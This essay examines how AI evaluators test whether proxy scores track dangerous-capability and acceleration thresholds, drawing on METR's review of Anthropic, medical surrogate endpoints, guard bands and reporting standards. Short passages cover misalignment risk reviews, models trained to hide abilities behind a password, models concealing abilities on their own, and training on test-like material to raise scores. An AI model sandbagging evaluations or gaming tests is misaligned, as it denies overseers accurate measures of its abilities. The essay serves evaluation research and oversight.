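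For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. Mowshowitz quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

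This measure is much closer to Anthropic's threshold than a time horizon is, because both concern the rate of progress, but it still depends on benchmarks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported METR's own caveats that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. A slow baseline would make later growth look like a larger acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

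Anthropic's threshold also requires that AI be a plausible cause of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Progress can speed up without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, found that three of four capability measures had accelerated and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Readers can't check METR's 80% estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing what drives the speed-up could help others go faster, according to ETV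 Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Anthropic's public risk report in August had described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the speed-up might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold. The public report's wording was much firmer than such uncertain estimates allowed.

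### Staff estimates and a tenfold speed-up

Anthropic's employees report far larger gains than a factor of two. In informal polls and interviews, those using its most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

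METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because one person's productivity is not the same as the company's rate of progress. It had similar doubts in May about a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report, citing the sample size, the question framing and how well the answers were calibrated (METR, 2026). The 2025 trial gives a concrete reason for caution, since the developers in it believed AI had saved them a fifth of their time when it had slowed them down by about as much.

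However, a twelvefold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company could both be right, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic project. Progress in capabilities comes from better software and more training compute. Suppose each contributes one unit of growth a year. If compute still adds one unit, doubling the total from two to four requires three units from software, or three times the old rate. Under other reasonable assumptions, the required software speedup is nearer 2.5 times.

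Software progress in turn depends on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of progress grows with the square root of labour, so making software progress three times as fast takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for software progress being 2 to 3 times as fast, which would take 4 to 9 times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's final guess is that researchers are now working about ten times as fast, though substantially more or less is also plausible.

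The result depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments count equally. If labour accounted for 70% of software progress, making software progress 2.5 times as fast would take 3.7 times the labour instead of 6.3. At 30%, it would take 21 times. The agreement between Cotra's tenfold and the staff's twelvefold figures is therefore encouraging but doesn't strongly confirm either.

Cotra's estimate is at METR's threshold for dangerous research automation. METR had judged that on-trend agents were unlikely to reach that threshold by about May 2026, arguing that a tenfold speed-up would require almost fully automated engineering. Anthropic staff told METR that AI still speeds up research mainly by assisting people. If Cotra is right, people may be able to work ten times as fast while still directing much of the research, and the fourth premise was too strong.

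### Progress in pretraining

A developer can measure pretraining progress by recording each new base model's perplexity on text it has not seen. This measure doesn't depend on employees' opinions or a set of tasks, so there is no human working time to estimate and no risk of running out of long tasks. But a better score can come from more computing power as well as from better research, so an analyst has to separate the two before drawing conclusions about research speed. Perplexity also leaves out gains from later training. METR saw Anthropic's data on the efficiency of its pretraining and reinforcement learning, but redactions keep readers from using the data.

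Some public evidence on who makes the improvements comes from METR, which in April 2026 classified the human and agent contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Anyone can inspect the entries, but success there may not carry over to a leading company's models. METR's July note on AI research benchmarks raised the same problem, that agents might find good solutions to "textbook" or "toy" problems and still be unable to improve algorithms that experts have already optimised heavily. It added that most such benchmarks have no human baseline, or one that covers only 8 or 40 hours of work.

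### When a safety verdict depends on limited ability

Errors in measuring capability also affect judgements about whether a model would act against its developer's wishes. On October 20, 2026, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, with Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

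A verdict on those grounds holds only while capabilities stay limited, so it depends on measuring them regularly and reliably. The October reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal risk report. Sixteen days later, METR's other team, which had much wider access, reported that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

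## How to test whether a proxy tracks its target

METR could argue that a model with a 20-hour time horizon would not make AI researchers ten times as fast, but it couldn't check the argument against data because it had no set of models for which it knew both the time horizon and the speedup. Most evaluators are in the same position, with a proxy score, a threshold for a different property and a plausible argument connecting the two. Statisticians, psychologists and measurement scientists have developed ways to test such arguments, which an evaluator can combine in six steps.

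### 1. Define the target and measure it on some systems

Machine learning researchers tend to jump from a broad idea, such as "safety", straight to a test. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, propose four levels taken from the social sciences. For the worry that a model could help people make biological weapons, the levels might be:

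- Background concept: the model makes such weapons easier to build.
- Systematised concept: the model raises the share of people with an undergraduate science degree who finish a fixed set of laboratory tasks in eight weeks.
- Measurement instrument: a randomised trial that counts who finishes.
- Measurements: the result for each participant.

Researchers usually skip the second level. Without it, a developer can't tell whether a trial or a quiz comes closer to what the threshold is about. Of the 445 benchmark articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 78.2% defined what they meant to measure, but experts dispute nearly half of those definitions, "harmlessness" being a typical case. (A second reviewer coded 46 of the articles again, and the average kappa between the two sets of answers was 0.524, so the percentages are approximate.)

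*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) distinguishes criteria, which people can observe directly, from constructs, which they can't. Accuracy on linear algebra textbook questions is a criterion, and mathematical reasoning is a construct. If a developer claims that a model good at olympiad problems is also good at textbook algebra, anyone can check by testing it on the textbook questions. Nobody can check a claim about human-level reasoning that way. So it helps to restate a threshold as a criterion where possible, even if the criterion is narrower than the original worry.

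The evaluator then measures the proxy and the target on the same systems, including some just above and just below the threshold, because systems far below it reveal little about what a score near it means. This step is uncommon, and only 31.2% of the articles in the review compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) calls the typical safety score a proxy of a proxy, because a test scenario stands in for safety and a number stands in for what the model did in the scenario. If a toxicity score falls from 0.48 to 0.23, nobody knows whether users encounter half as much harm, because nobody has compared the score with what users experience.

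Once a product is in use, its deployment can supply the missing data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in a set of more than 300,000 real interactions.

### 2. Compare verdicts at the cutoff

The evaluator needs to know how often the proxy and the target lead to the same verdict. Many researchers would calculate a correlation between the two measurements, but a high correlation doesn't show that the cutoff is in the right place. If every armpit reading were exactly 0.67 °C below the core temperature, the correlation would be perfect, but a 38 °C cutoff applied to the armpit reading would miss every fever between 38 and 38.67 °C.

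The table shows an invented example with 100 AI systems, 20 of which exceed the target threshold. One column uses a borrowed cutoff, and the other uses a lower cutoff that the evaluator chose after measuring the target.

| | Borrowed cutoff | Recalibrated cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Systems flagged | 10 | 30 |
| Correct flags | 9 | 18 |
| False alarms | 1 | 12 |
| Missed systems | 11 | 2 |
| Correctly cleared | 79 | 68 |
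| Sensitivity | 45% | 90% |
| Specificity | 99% | 85% |

Sensitivity is the share of systems truly above the threshold that the cutoff flags (9 of 20 for the borrowed cutoff). Specificity is the share of systems truly below the threshold that the cutoff clears (79 of 80). The overall share of correct classifications is a poor guide because it is higher for the borrowed cutoff (88%) than for the recalibrated one (86%), even though the borrowed cutoff misses more than half of the systems above the threshold.

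The better cutoff depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Let M be the harm from missing a system above the threshold and F the harm from a false alarm. The total harm is 11M + F with the borrowed cutoff and 2M + 12F with the recalibrated one. The recalibrated cutoff is therefore better whenever M is more than 11/9 of F, or about 1.2 times F. If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the totals are 111F for the borrowed cutoff and 32F for the recalibrated one.

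A third policy is to flag all 100 systems, which produces 80 false alarms (80F) and no misses. It beats the recalibrated cutoff once a miss is more than 34 times as bad as a false alarm. Where a miss could be a thousand times as bad, a test with 90% sensitivity therefore isn't good enough to exempt any system from safeguards. More generally, Salaudeen and colleagues point out in a footnote that even a perfectly measured property can lead to an invalid claim if the threshold ignores the consequences of misclassification.

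A cleared system may still exceed the threshold. The borrowed cutoff clears 90 systems, of which 11 (12%) exceed the threshold, and the recalibrated one clears 70, of which 2 (3%) do. These shares depend on how many of the systems tested exceed the threshold. If half of them did and the recalibrated cutoff kept its sensitivity and specificity, about 10% of the systems it cleared would exceed the threshold instead of 3%. As models improve and more of them exceed the threshold, a clean result on the same test becomes weaker evidence that a system is below it.

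The figures for the recalibrated cutoff also overstate its accuracy, because the evaluator chose the cutoff using the same 100 systems it was then scored on. A fair check needs new systems. Even with new systems, 18 correct flags out of 20 is a small enough sample that the 95% interval for the true sensitivity runs from about 70% to 97%.

### 3. Leave a margin near the line

Every verdict near a cutoff is uncertain, and inspectors of physical goods have a standard way to handle this. JCGM 106:2012, a guide from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, separates the limit a product must meet from the limit an inspector applies to the measurement. The gap is called a guard band. An inspector who wants to protect buyers makes the second limit stricter than the first and rejects some good products as a result.

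Suppose an AI rule applies to any system that can complete at least 50% of a set of real tasks. The evaluator has a 100-question test, already calibrated so that the score estimates that rate. At 50%, the score has a standard error of about 5 points from chance alone. An evaluator who accepts at most a 5% risk of clearing a system exactly at the threshold needs a guard band of 1.645 × 5, or about 8 points. The evaluator can then rule the capability out for scores below 42% and, by the same reasoning, rule it in for scores above 58%. Scores in between require more testing.

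With 400 questions, the band shrinks to about 4 points. But systems with the same score perform differently on real tasks, which adds a second error. If their true rates scatter around the predicted rate with a standard deviation of 4 points, the combined error is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors.

| Questions in the test | Sampling error | Combined error | Guard band |
|---|---|---|---|
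| 100 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 10.5 |
| 400 | 2.5 | 4.7 | 7.8 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 4.0 | 6.6 |

Adding questions cannot narrow the band below 6.6 points; only better linking evidence can. Error bars in AI evaluations, if they appear at all, usually cover only sampling error. Only 16.0% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

If misses are much worse than false alarms, the evaluator can treat every score in the band as over the threshold. "Cannot rule out" verdicts on biological and cyber capabilities work this way, although nobody has calculated how wide the band should be for them.

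### 4. Check that changing the proxy changes the target

Medicine has long experience with proxies. A drug trial that waits for deaths can take years, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure or tumour size, instead of the outcome patients care about.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the standard warning about relying on a proxy. Its patients had survived a heart attack and had at least six premature heartbeats an hour. Doctors hoped that suppressing these beats with drugs would prevent sudden death. The researchers randomised only patients whose premature beats a drug had already suppressed, so the proxy had improved before the comparison began. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, had died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo, according to Journal Watch (1991). The review *Flecainide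 in Structural Heart Disease* puts the risk of death from arrhythmia at 3.6 times as high on the drugs, with an interval from 1.7 to 7.9.

The researchers stopped this part of the trial early. A drug that improved the proxy had worsened the target, presumably through some effect that a count of extra beats didn't capture.

The statistician Ross Prentice set out formal conditions for a sound surrogate in 1989, as the trial's first results appeared. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, a review of the methods, describe three:

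1. The surrogate predicts the outcome.
2. The surrogate captures all of the treatment's effect. Among patients with the same surrogate value, knowing who got the treatment reveals nothing more about the outcome.
3. Any effect of the treatment on the surrogate leads to an effect on the outcome.

These conditions are very hard to confirm. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* adds that meeting them doesn't guarantee a causal link, because some other factor may affect both the surrogate and the outcome. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for reporting drug trials, calls the conditions "conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice".

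Researchers now prefer to compare many trials. They calculate the treatment's effect on the surrogate and on the outcome in each trial, then see whether the first predicts the second. Blood pressure does well on this test. Manyara and colleagues cite an analysis of 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants, in which larger reductions in blood pressure went with proportionally larger reductions in strokes, heart failure and deaths. But the link varied between classes of drug and doesn't automatically extend to treatments that aren't drugs.

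Regulators often accept much weaker evidence that a proxy tracks its target. Weir and Taylor report on 194 US approvals of cancer drugs between 1992 and 2019 that relied on surrogates. Of these, 61% had no documented correlation between the surrogate and survival, and only 5% had a consistently high one. They also describe a hierarchy of evidence for surrogates, which has a fairly natural counterpart in AI.

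| Level | In medicine | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (weakest) | The link is biologically plausible | Experts think a quiz covers skills that a novice would need |
| 2 | Patients with better surrogate values do better | Models with higher quiz scores give people more help |
| 1 (strongest) | Treatments that improve the surrogate improve the outcome | Changes that raise a model's score also raise the help it gives |

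Developers' biology tests mostly have the weakest level of evidence. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) warns that a surrogate based on correlations may turn out to be the wrong thing to measure.

#### The smallest proxy gain that counts

The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the surrogate from which researchers can conclude there is also an effect on the outcome. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) adapts the idea to companies that change AI products often. Each past change, such as a new prompt or model, counts as one trial. The proxy is the change in an automated test score, and the target is the change in what users experience, which the company measures with an A/B test (a randomised experiment on live users).

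In Schultzberg's worked example, a company runs an AI support agent and has records of 200 past changes. A gain of 2.94 percentage points on the test predicts a gain of about 0.28 points in the share of customers' problems that the agent resolves. The gain in resolved problems varies among changes with that test result, with a standard deviation of about 0.22 points, so one in ten would bring no benefit or do harm. If the company accepts that risk, 2.94 points is the surrogate threshold effect.

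The company would ship changes that score above the shipping threshold, drop those below −3.02, and A/B test the rest. Four out of five changes would need an A/B test, even though test gains explain 60% of the variation in real gains. If they explained only 30%, the shipping threshold at the same 10% risk would rise to about 4.8 points.

Schultzberg describes three complications. First, random error in both measurements makes a real link look weaker. In the example, the raw records would show a squared correlation of 0.24 instead of 0.60, though the company can correct for this if it knows the size of the errors. Second, the threshold is only an estimate. In simulations with a target of at most 5% harmful launches, the rule exceeded the target a fifth of the time with 100 past changes and 6% of the time with 400. Third, pooling different kinds of change can create a link where none exists.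 Schultzberg constructs an example with two kinds of change. The test predicts nothing within either kind, but pooling them gives a squared correlation of 0.81.

The method can also show that a proxy is useless. Schultzberg applied it to 183 headline experiments from the website Upworthy, where a language model had rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. Both the ratings and the click rates were fairly precise, but gains in clarity explained only about 2% of the variation in gains in clicks, so clarity may be the wrong thing to test when the target is clicks. The shipping threshold came out at 134 points on a 100-point scale, which meant no headline could qualify without an experiment.

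#### What transfers from medicine to AI

Prentice's criteria are a poor fit for AI tests because they require the surrogate and the outcome for the same person, while an AI test scores a model's answers and the outcome concerns its users. But the question behind them still applies to any change to a model. Could the change raise the score without affecting the target, or affect the target in a way the score doesn't capture? For example, training on questions that resemble the test could raise the score without affecting the target.

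Trial-level correlation and the surrogate threshold effect work well for companies that can look back on hundreds of comparable changes, but poorly for dangerous capabilities, where there may be only one or two trials of the target. Shipping decisions also depend on whether a change helps, whereas a capability threshold concerns how capable a model is, so a developer would have to calibrate the proxy against the target's level as well as against changes in it.

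Numerical cutoffs from medicine should not be used to test proxies for AI systems. Germany's health technology institute, IQWiG, regards the evidence for a surrogate as highly reliable if the lower end of the 95% interval for its correlation with the outcome is at least 0.85. IQWiG wrote that figure for treatment effects in cancer trials, so applying it to a correlation between two benchmarks across a set of models would mean using a threshold written for a different property.

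### 5. Control for general strength

Pooling models of very different sizes can make a proxy seem to track its target when it doesn't, because large models beat small ones on almost every test. Across 50 models, scores on a virology quiz could correlate with how well the models help with laboratory work simply because both rise with model size.

Psychologists check a test for convergent validity, meaning that it agrees with other tests of the same thing, and discriminant validity, meaning that it agrees less with tests of different things. A virology quiz should therefore track other measures of virology skill more closely than it tracks a test of tax law. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 35.2% of articles compared their benchmark with others on a similar subject. Bean and colleagues also recommend testing side skills separately, such as following a strict answer format. About a fifth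 of benchmarks require such a format, so a model may fail because it gets the format wrong, even if it knows the answer.

*Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) shows how to test whether a proxy adds information beyond a model's general strength. Developers often test models in smaller languages with machine translations of MMLU, a broad English multiple-choice exam. The researchers ran 29 models on these translations and on tests that local authors wrote, to see whether the translated scores predict the local ones. They fitted two regressions for each pair of tests. The first predicted the local score from the model's size and its reading comprehension in the language. The second added the translated score as a predictor. If the second predicts no better than the first, the proxy adds nothing beyond general strength.

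| Local test | Rank agreement | Extra variation explained | Verdict on the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish university entrance and licensing exams | 0.89 | 12.8% | Robust |
| Estonian school exams | 0.88 | 2.4% | Robust |
| Lithuanian exams | 0.87 | 7.6% | Robust |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quiz | 0.85 | 4.1% | Robust |
| Danish citizenship test | 0.82 | 0.9% | Marginal |
| Estonian exams (smaller set) | 0.72 | 5.9% | Marginal |
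| Facts about Sweden | 0.51 | 3.5% | No significant signal |

Rank agreement here is Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order. A value of 0.82 means roughly nine out of ten pairs of models are in the same order on both tests. The Danish citizenship test reaches that level, but this is weaker evidence for the proxy than most people would think. The translated exam explains less than 1% more of the variation than model size and reading comprehension already do, and that small gain loses statistical significance without the Llama models.

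The proxy worked best where the two exams covered similar subjects. It did worst on the test of facts about Sweden, but that was also the only test without multiple-choice answers, so the format may have contributed to the weak result. With 29 models, all the estimates are rough. A "robust" verdict means only that the signal held up in every check, including the removal of any one of 17 model families.

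According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, standard statistical methods for estimating an underlying ability from many benchmarks tend to recover little more than a model's size. The thesis proposes a method that explicitly accounts for size. The resulting ability estimates predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than estimates based on scaling laws alone.

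A proxy that tracks only a model's general strength can still be useful, since a stronger model may well be more helpful to a novice in a laboratory. But then the evaluator might as well use the model's size or any broad benchmark, which are easier to measure. Such a proxy also fails for models with uneven abilities. If a developer removes biology texts from the training data, or adds many more, the model's ability in biology might change a lot while its general strength will hardly change.

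### 6. Retest when something changes

A link between a proxy and its target has been shown only for the systems, training and test conditions in which someone observed it. Exam boards assume this, so they equate scores on each new version of an exam with scores on the old ones.

People can also apply evidence too broadly when it supports caution. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors extended the CAST result from patients with a recent heart attack to people with quite different heart conditions, for whom there was no direct evidence. In cancer, how well progression-free survival (the time before a tumour grows) works as a surrogate varies with the treatment, cancer type and stage.

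For AI, several events should prompt a new check:

- A new model scores outside the range of the models in the calibration.
- The developer trains on material that resembles the test.
- Users get tools, or more run-time compute, that the test didn't allow.
- The evaluator switches to another model as grader, or the graded model's style changes.

It is easy to overlook that a grader's error rates can differ between the versions being compared. Schultzberg gives the example of a grader that passes 90% of good answers and rejects 95% of bad ones. If it is three percentage points less likely to pass good answers from the new version of a product, a true improvement of 2 points shows up as a decline of 0.25 points. Running the test longer would reduce the random error in that figure but would not correct the bias.

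Relying on a proxy test can also hide its failures. If a company ships every change that scores high, it stops running the experiments that would show when high scores no longer bring real gains. Schultzberg proposes sending a random sample of the qualifying changes to an A/B test anyway. The same reasoning applies to safety tests. If a developer runs slow, careful studies only on models that score above an alert level, it will find the proxy's false alarms but not its misses. To estimate sensitivity, it also has to run the careful study on some models that scored below that level.

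### Few models, and targets that nobody can safely measure

One objection is that a developer of frontier models can't do most of this. There may be five or ten models near a threshold worldwide, not 100, and nobody can directly measure how many people a model would help to build a weapon.

Testing a proxy on only a few models leaves its true error rate very uncertain. If it gives the right verdict on all five models tested, its true error rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. For ten models the figure is 26%, and for thirty it is just under 10%. An evaluator can get more data points by testing one model with different tools, time limits and amounts of run-time compute, but these versions share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so ten of them provide much less evidence than ten separate models. Adding older, weaker models enlarges the sample but moves it away from the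 capability range that matters.

Because of the second difficulty, evaluators have to use substitutes for the full measurement. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* recommends evaluating medical AI in stages modelled on the phases of drug trials. This suggests that evaluators could combine the substitutes by starting with evidence that is cheap to collect and spending more as the stakes rise.

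**Partial trials** measure a safe portion of the target with real people. The best example in biology is the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which used a harmless virus. Unlike a quiz, such a trial puts an upper limit on the success rate for the whole process. Anyone who completes the whole process must complete each necessary part, so the success rate for the whole can't exceed the rate for any necessary part, for similar people with the same time and help. About 5% of the novices with AI models completed the core laboratory tasks, or up to about 13% allowing for sampling error, and the full process would have been at least as hard for them. A partial trial doesn't put an upper limit on uplift, however, because a model might help most with the steps that the trial left out.

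Deliberately modified models let a developer vary one ability while keeping the rest of a model roughly constant. A developer could train two copies of a model, one with biology texts and one without, and see whether the test separates them. This would help show whether the test tracks biology knowledge or only general strength, which a comparison of existing models leaves open. A developer could also train models to hide abilities unless the prompt contains a password, then ask testers who don't know the password to find them. The share they find estimates the test's sensitivity to hidden abilities. This estimate may be too high, since an ability that engineers hid could be easier to bring out than one that a model conceals for its own reasons. Neither experiment shows which score corresponds to the threshold, because the developer still hasn't measured the target.

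**Expert forecasts** are the cheapest substitute and the weakest. Their value comes from checking them later, so experts need to write down numbers before a trial's results come out. The experts whom Hong and colleagues surveyed expected AI models to help novices far more than the trial could detect. That is a reason to discount similar forecasts, but it is one result, and a track record requires many. A forecaster who is right only 60% of the time has about a one-in-six chance of getting at least eight out of ten questions right, and so looking like someone who is right 80% of the time. Results from trials of dangerous capabilities come out perhaps a few times a year, so forecasters will need to practise on related questions that can be answered sooner, such as how much a model speeds up ordinary laboratory work.

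## What an evaluation report should state

An evaluator who has tested a proxy still has to report the result so that others can check the step from score to verdict. Batalis describes a graduate school journal club that asked "What was actually measured?" and "What claims does that support?" Developers often leave the second question unanswered. The LessWrong post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticizes OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for usually not explaining why their results, which often look strong, indicate safety, especially in biology and cybersecurity.

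A reader can follow the step from score to verdict if the report gives:

- the quantity measured, with the exact version of the system and the test conditions
- the threshold, who wrote it and which property they wrote it for
- the linking evidence, or a plain statement that none exists
- the uncertainty, both in the score and in the link
- when the evaluator fixed the cutoff, and who can confirm the date
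- what the verdict triggers, including when the result is inconclusive

Even the name of the tested model can be hard to get right. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, software screened every prompt sent to Claude Fable 5 for questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. Through the API, which most evaluators used, flagged prompts produced a refusal. In Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered them instead, and in Claude Code only a separate log entry recorded the switch. An evaluator who didn't search the logs could have published a "Fable 5" score that partly measured Opus 4.8.

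### Rewriting "false positive rates pass the 80% rule"

Suppose an auditor tests a bank's fraud detector on 2,000 honest customers from each of two groups. The detector wrongly flags 100 people in group A (5%) and 120 in group B (6%). The auditor divides the lower rate by the higher, gets 0.83, and writes, "False positive rates pass the 80% rule."

That sentence gives a quantity and a threshold but leaves out the rates, and the threshold comes from a guideline about hiring. Even if 0.8 were the right limit, the sample is too small to show that the system meets it. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.64 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with both a clear failure and no difference between the rates.

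To replace the borrowed threshold, the bank has to decide how large a gap does serious harm. Suppose its records of three earlier detectors show that group B customers closed their accounts noticeably more often once the gap passed 20 false flags per 1,000 honest customers. The bank makes that its limit in March and files it with its regulator, and the audit takes place in May. The auditor could then write:

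> The detector wrongly flagged 100 of 2,000 honest customers in group A (5%) and 120 of 2,000 in group B (6%). "Honest" means that investigators found no fraud within six months. The gap is 10 per 1,000, with a 95% interval from −4 to 24. The bank filed its limit of 20 per 1,000 with the regulator two months before the audit. The limit is based on customer losses under three earlier detectors, so it is also uncertain. The bank would withdraw the detector if the gap were above the limit. This result does not rule out such a gap, so the bank will keep the detector in its trial branches and test 16,000 customers per group.

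The verdict has changed from a pass to "not yet known". The larger sample would shrink the margin of error to about 5 per 1,000. If the gap stayed at 10, the interval would then run from 5 to 15 and the detector would pass.

An auditor without such records can end the report with the interval and give no verdict. New York City's rule for hiring tools similarly requires ratios but sets no pass mark.

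### STREAM

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed reporting standard for tests of dangerous capabilities. STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports", and the first version covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It has 28 criteria in six groups. The researchers revised it after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

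| Group | Criteria | What the developer has to report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The capability and type of attacker at issue, the scores that would rule the capability in or out, and a sample question with an answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and format of questions, the origin of the answer key, and how people or a model graded the answers |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The exact version tested, the safeguards switched on, and the methods used to draw out its abilities |
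| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores, their uncertainty, and results under other test conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Who the human comparison group was and how it did, or why there was none and what replaced it |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, forecasts for later models, time for review, and disagreements |

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so a test with one kind of grader and a human baseline has to meet 23 of the 28.

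Each criterion has a "minimum" and a "full credit" level. A report gets half a point for meeting the minimum, a full point for also meeting all or most of the full-credit requirements, and nothing otherwise. For example, under the criterion on ruling capabilities in or out, a developer gets no points if it reports only that its model scored 59% on a virology test where experts averaged 22%, because readers can't tell whether the score is strong evidence of anything. The developer gets half a point by adding, for instance, that a very low score would be strong evidence against the capability but a high score would be only weak evidence for it. For the full point, it also has to name the score ranges, briefly justify them and state whether it set them before or after running the test.

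McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of a full answer. The developer has registered in advance that a score below 60% would rule out expert-level troubleshooting skill, because undergraduates average 60% and multiple-choice questions are much easier than helping someone in a laboratory. A higher score is only minor evidence of the capability, and more testing would be needed. The example also includes the caveat that about 30% of the questions concern a narrow set of techniques that most attackers would not use.

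Another criterion covers what evidence would have changed the developer's overall conclusion. For full credit, the developer must state whether it had registered this in advance. The invented answer lists five conditions that the company shared with the UK and US government AI institutes before testing, any three of which would have raised the model's risk level. One is that the model improves novices' results by at least 30 percentage points. Mowshowitz found such conditions missing from the biology verdict on Mythos 5.2.

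STREAM counts only what appears in a single document. If the paper behind a benchmark includes a human baseline and the developer's report leaves it out, the report doesn't comply. This rule means readers don't have to guess whether an older baseline still applies. For example, OpenAI changed ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory protocols, from multiple choice to open-ended questions for its report on the o3 model. A human score from the multiple-choice version would be a poor cutoff for the open-ended one, although McCaslin and colleagues accept that such a change can make a test better. Readers can see this problem only if the developer reports the change.

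A test gets full credit for the rule-in and rule-out criterion by meeting only the minimum requirements if the developer states that the test contributes little to the safety assessment. A developer could say this about every test to avoid the harder requirements, but it would still have to explain under results interpretation which evidence its conclusion rests on.

McCaslin and colleagues tried the scoring on several existing model reports while drafting the standard, and five people graded two recent reports with a near-final version to see whether the graders agreed. They used these trials to improve the wording. The graded report in the paper's chart is invented, so the chart doesn't show how well real developers comply.

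### Evaluation Cards

STREAM requires developers to write new material. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, instead built software that combines benchmark descriptions, test run records and model information that are already public. They argue that evaluators have rarely adopted forms they must fill in by hand.

The software replaces a bare score with a path that shows where the score came from. For example, it traces "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" to the accuracy that the company Artificial Analysis reported on advanced questions from MATH-500. A threshold written for the whole MATH benchmark might not suit that subset.

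The cards also show whether each score comes with enough settings to repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether it is comparable with other scores. Reuel and colleagues applied the system to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results.

- At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of results.
- For the median benchmark, only 10.7% of the documentation fields had any content.
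- Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark.
- Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases.

The software extracts most fields automatically, so some of the missing information may exist in places it does not search. The differences between organisations matter more for thresholds. A second tester could easily have scored Claude Opus 5 below Anthropic's 0.80 cutoff instead of at 0.802.

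Evaluation Cards can help a reader trace a score, but they don't record commitments that the evaluator made before running the test. They therefore can't show whether the evaluator moved the cutoff after seeing the score. Reuel and colleagues leave those commitments to separate preregistration systems, in which researchers file their plans in advance.

### Refusal rates and Anthropic's recommendations

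Whereas STREAM covers what a model can do, Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) is about safety evaluations, which it defines as measures of how prone a model is to cause or contribute to harm. It points out that calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means only that the model did better on a set of tests somebody built.

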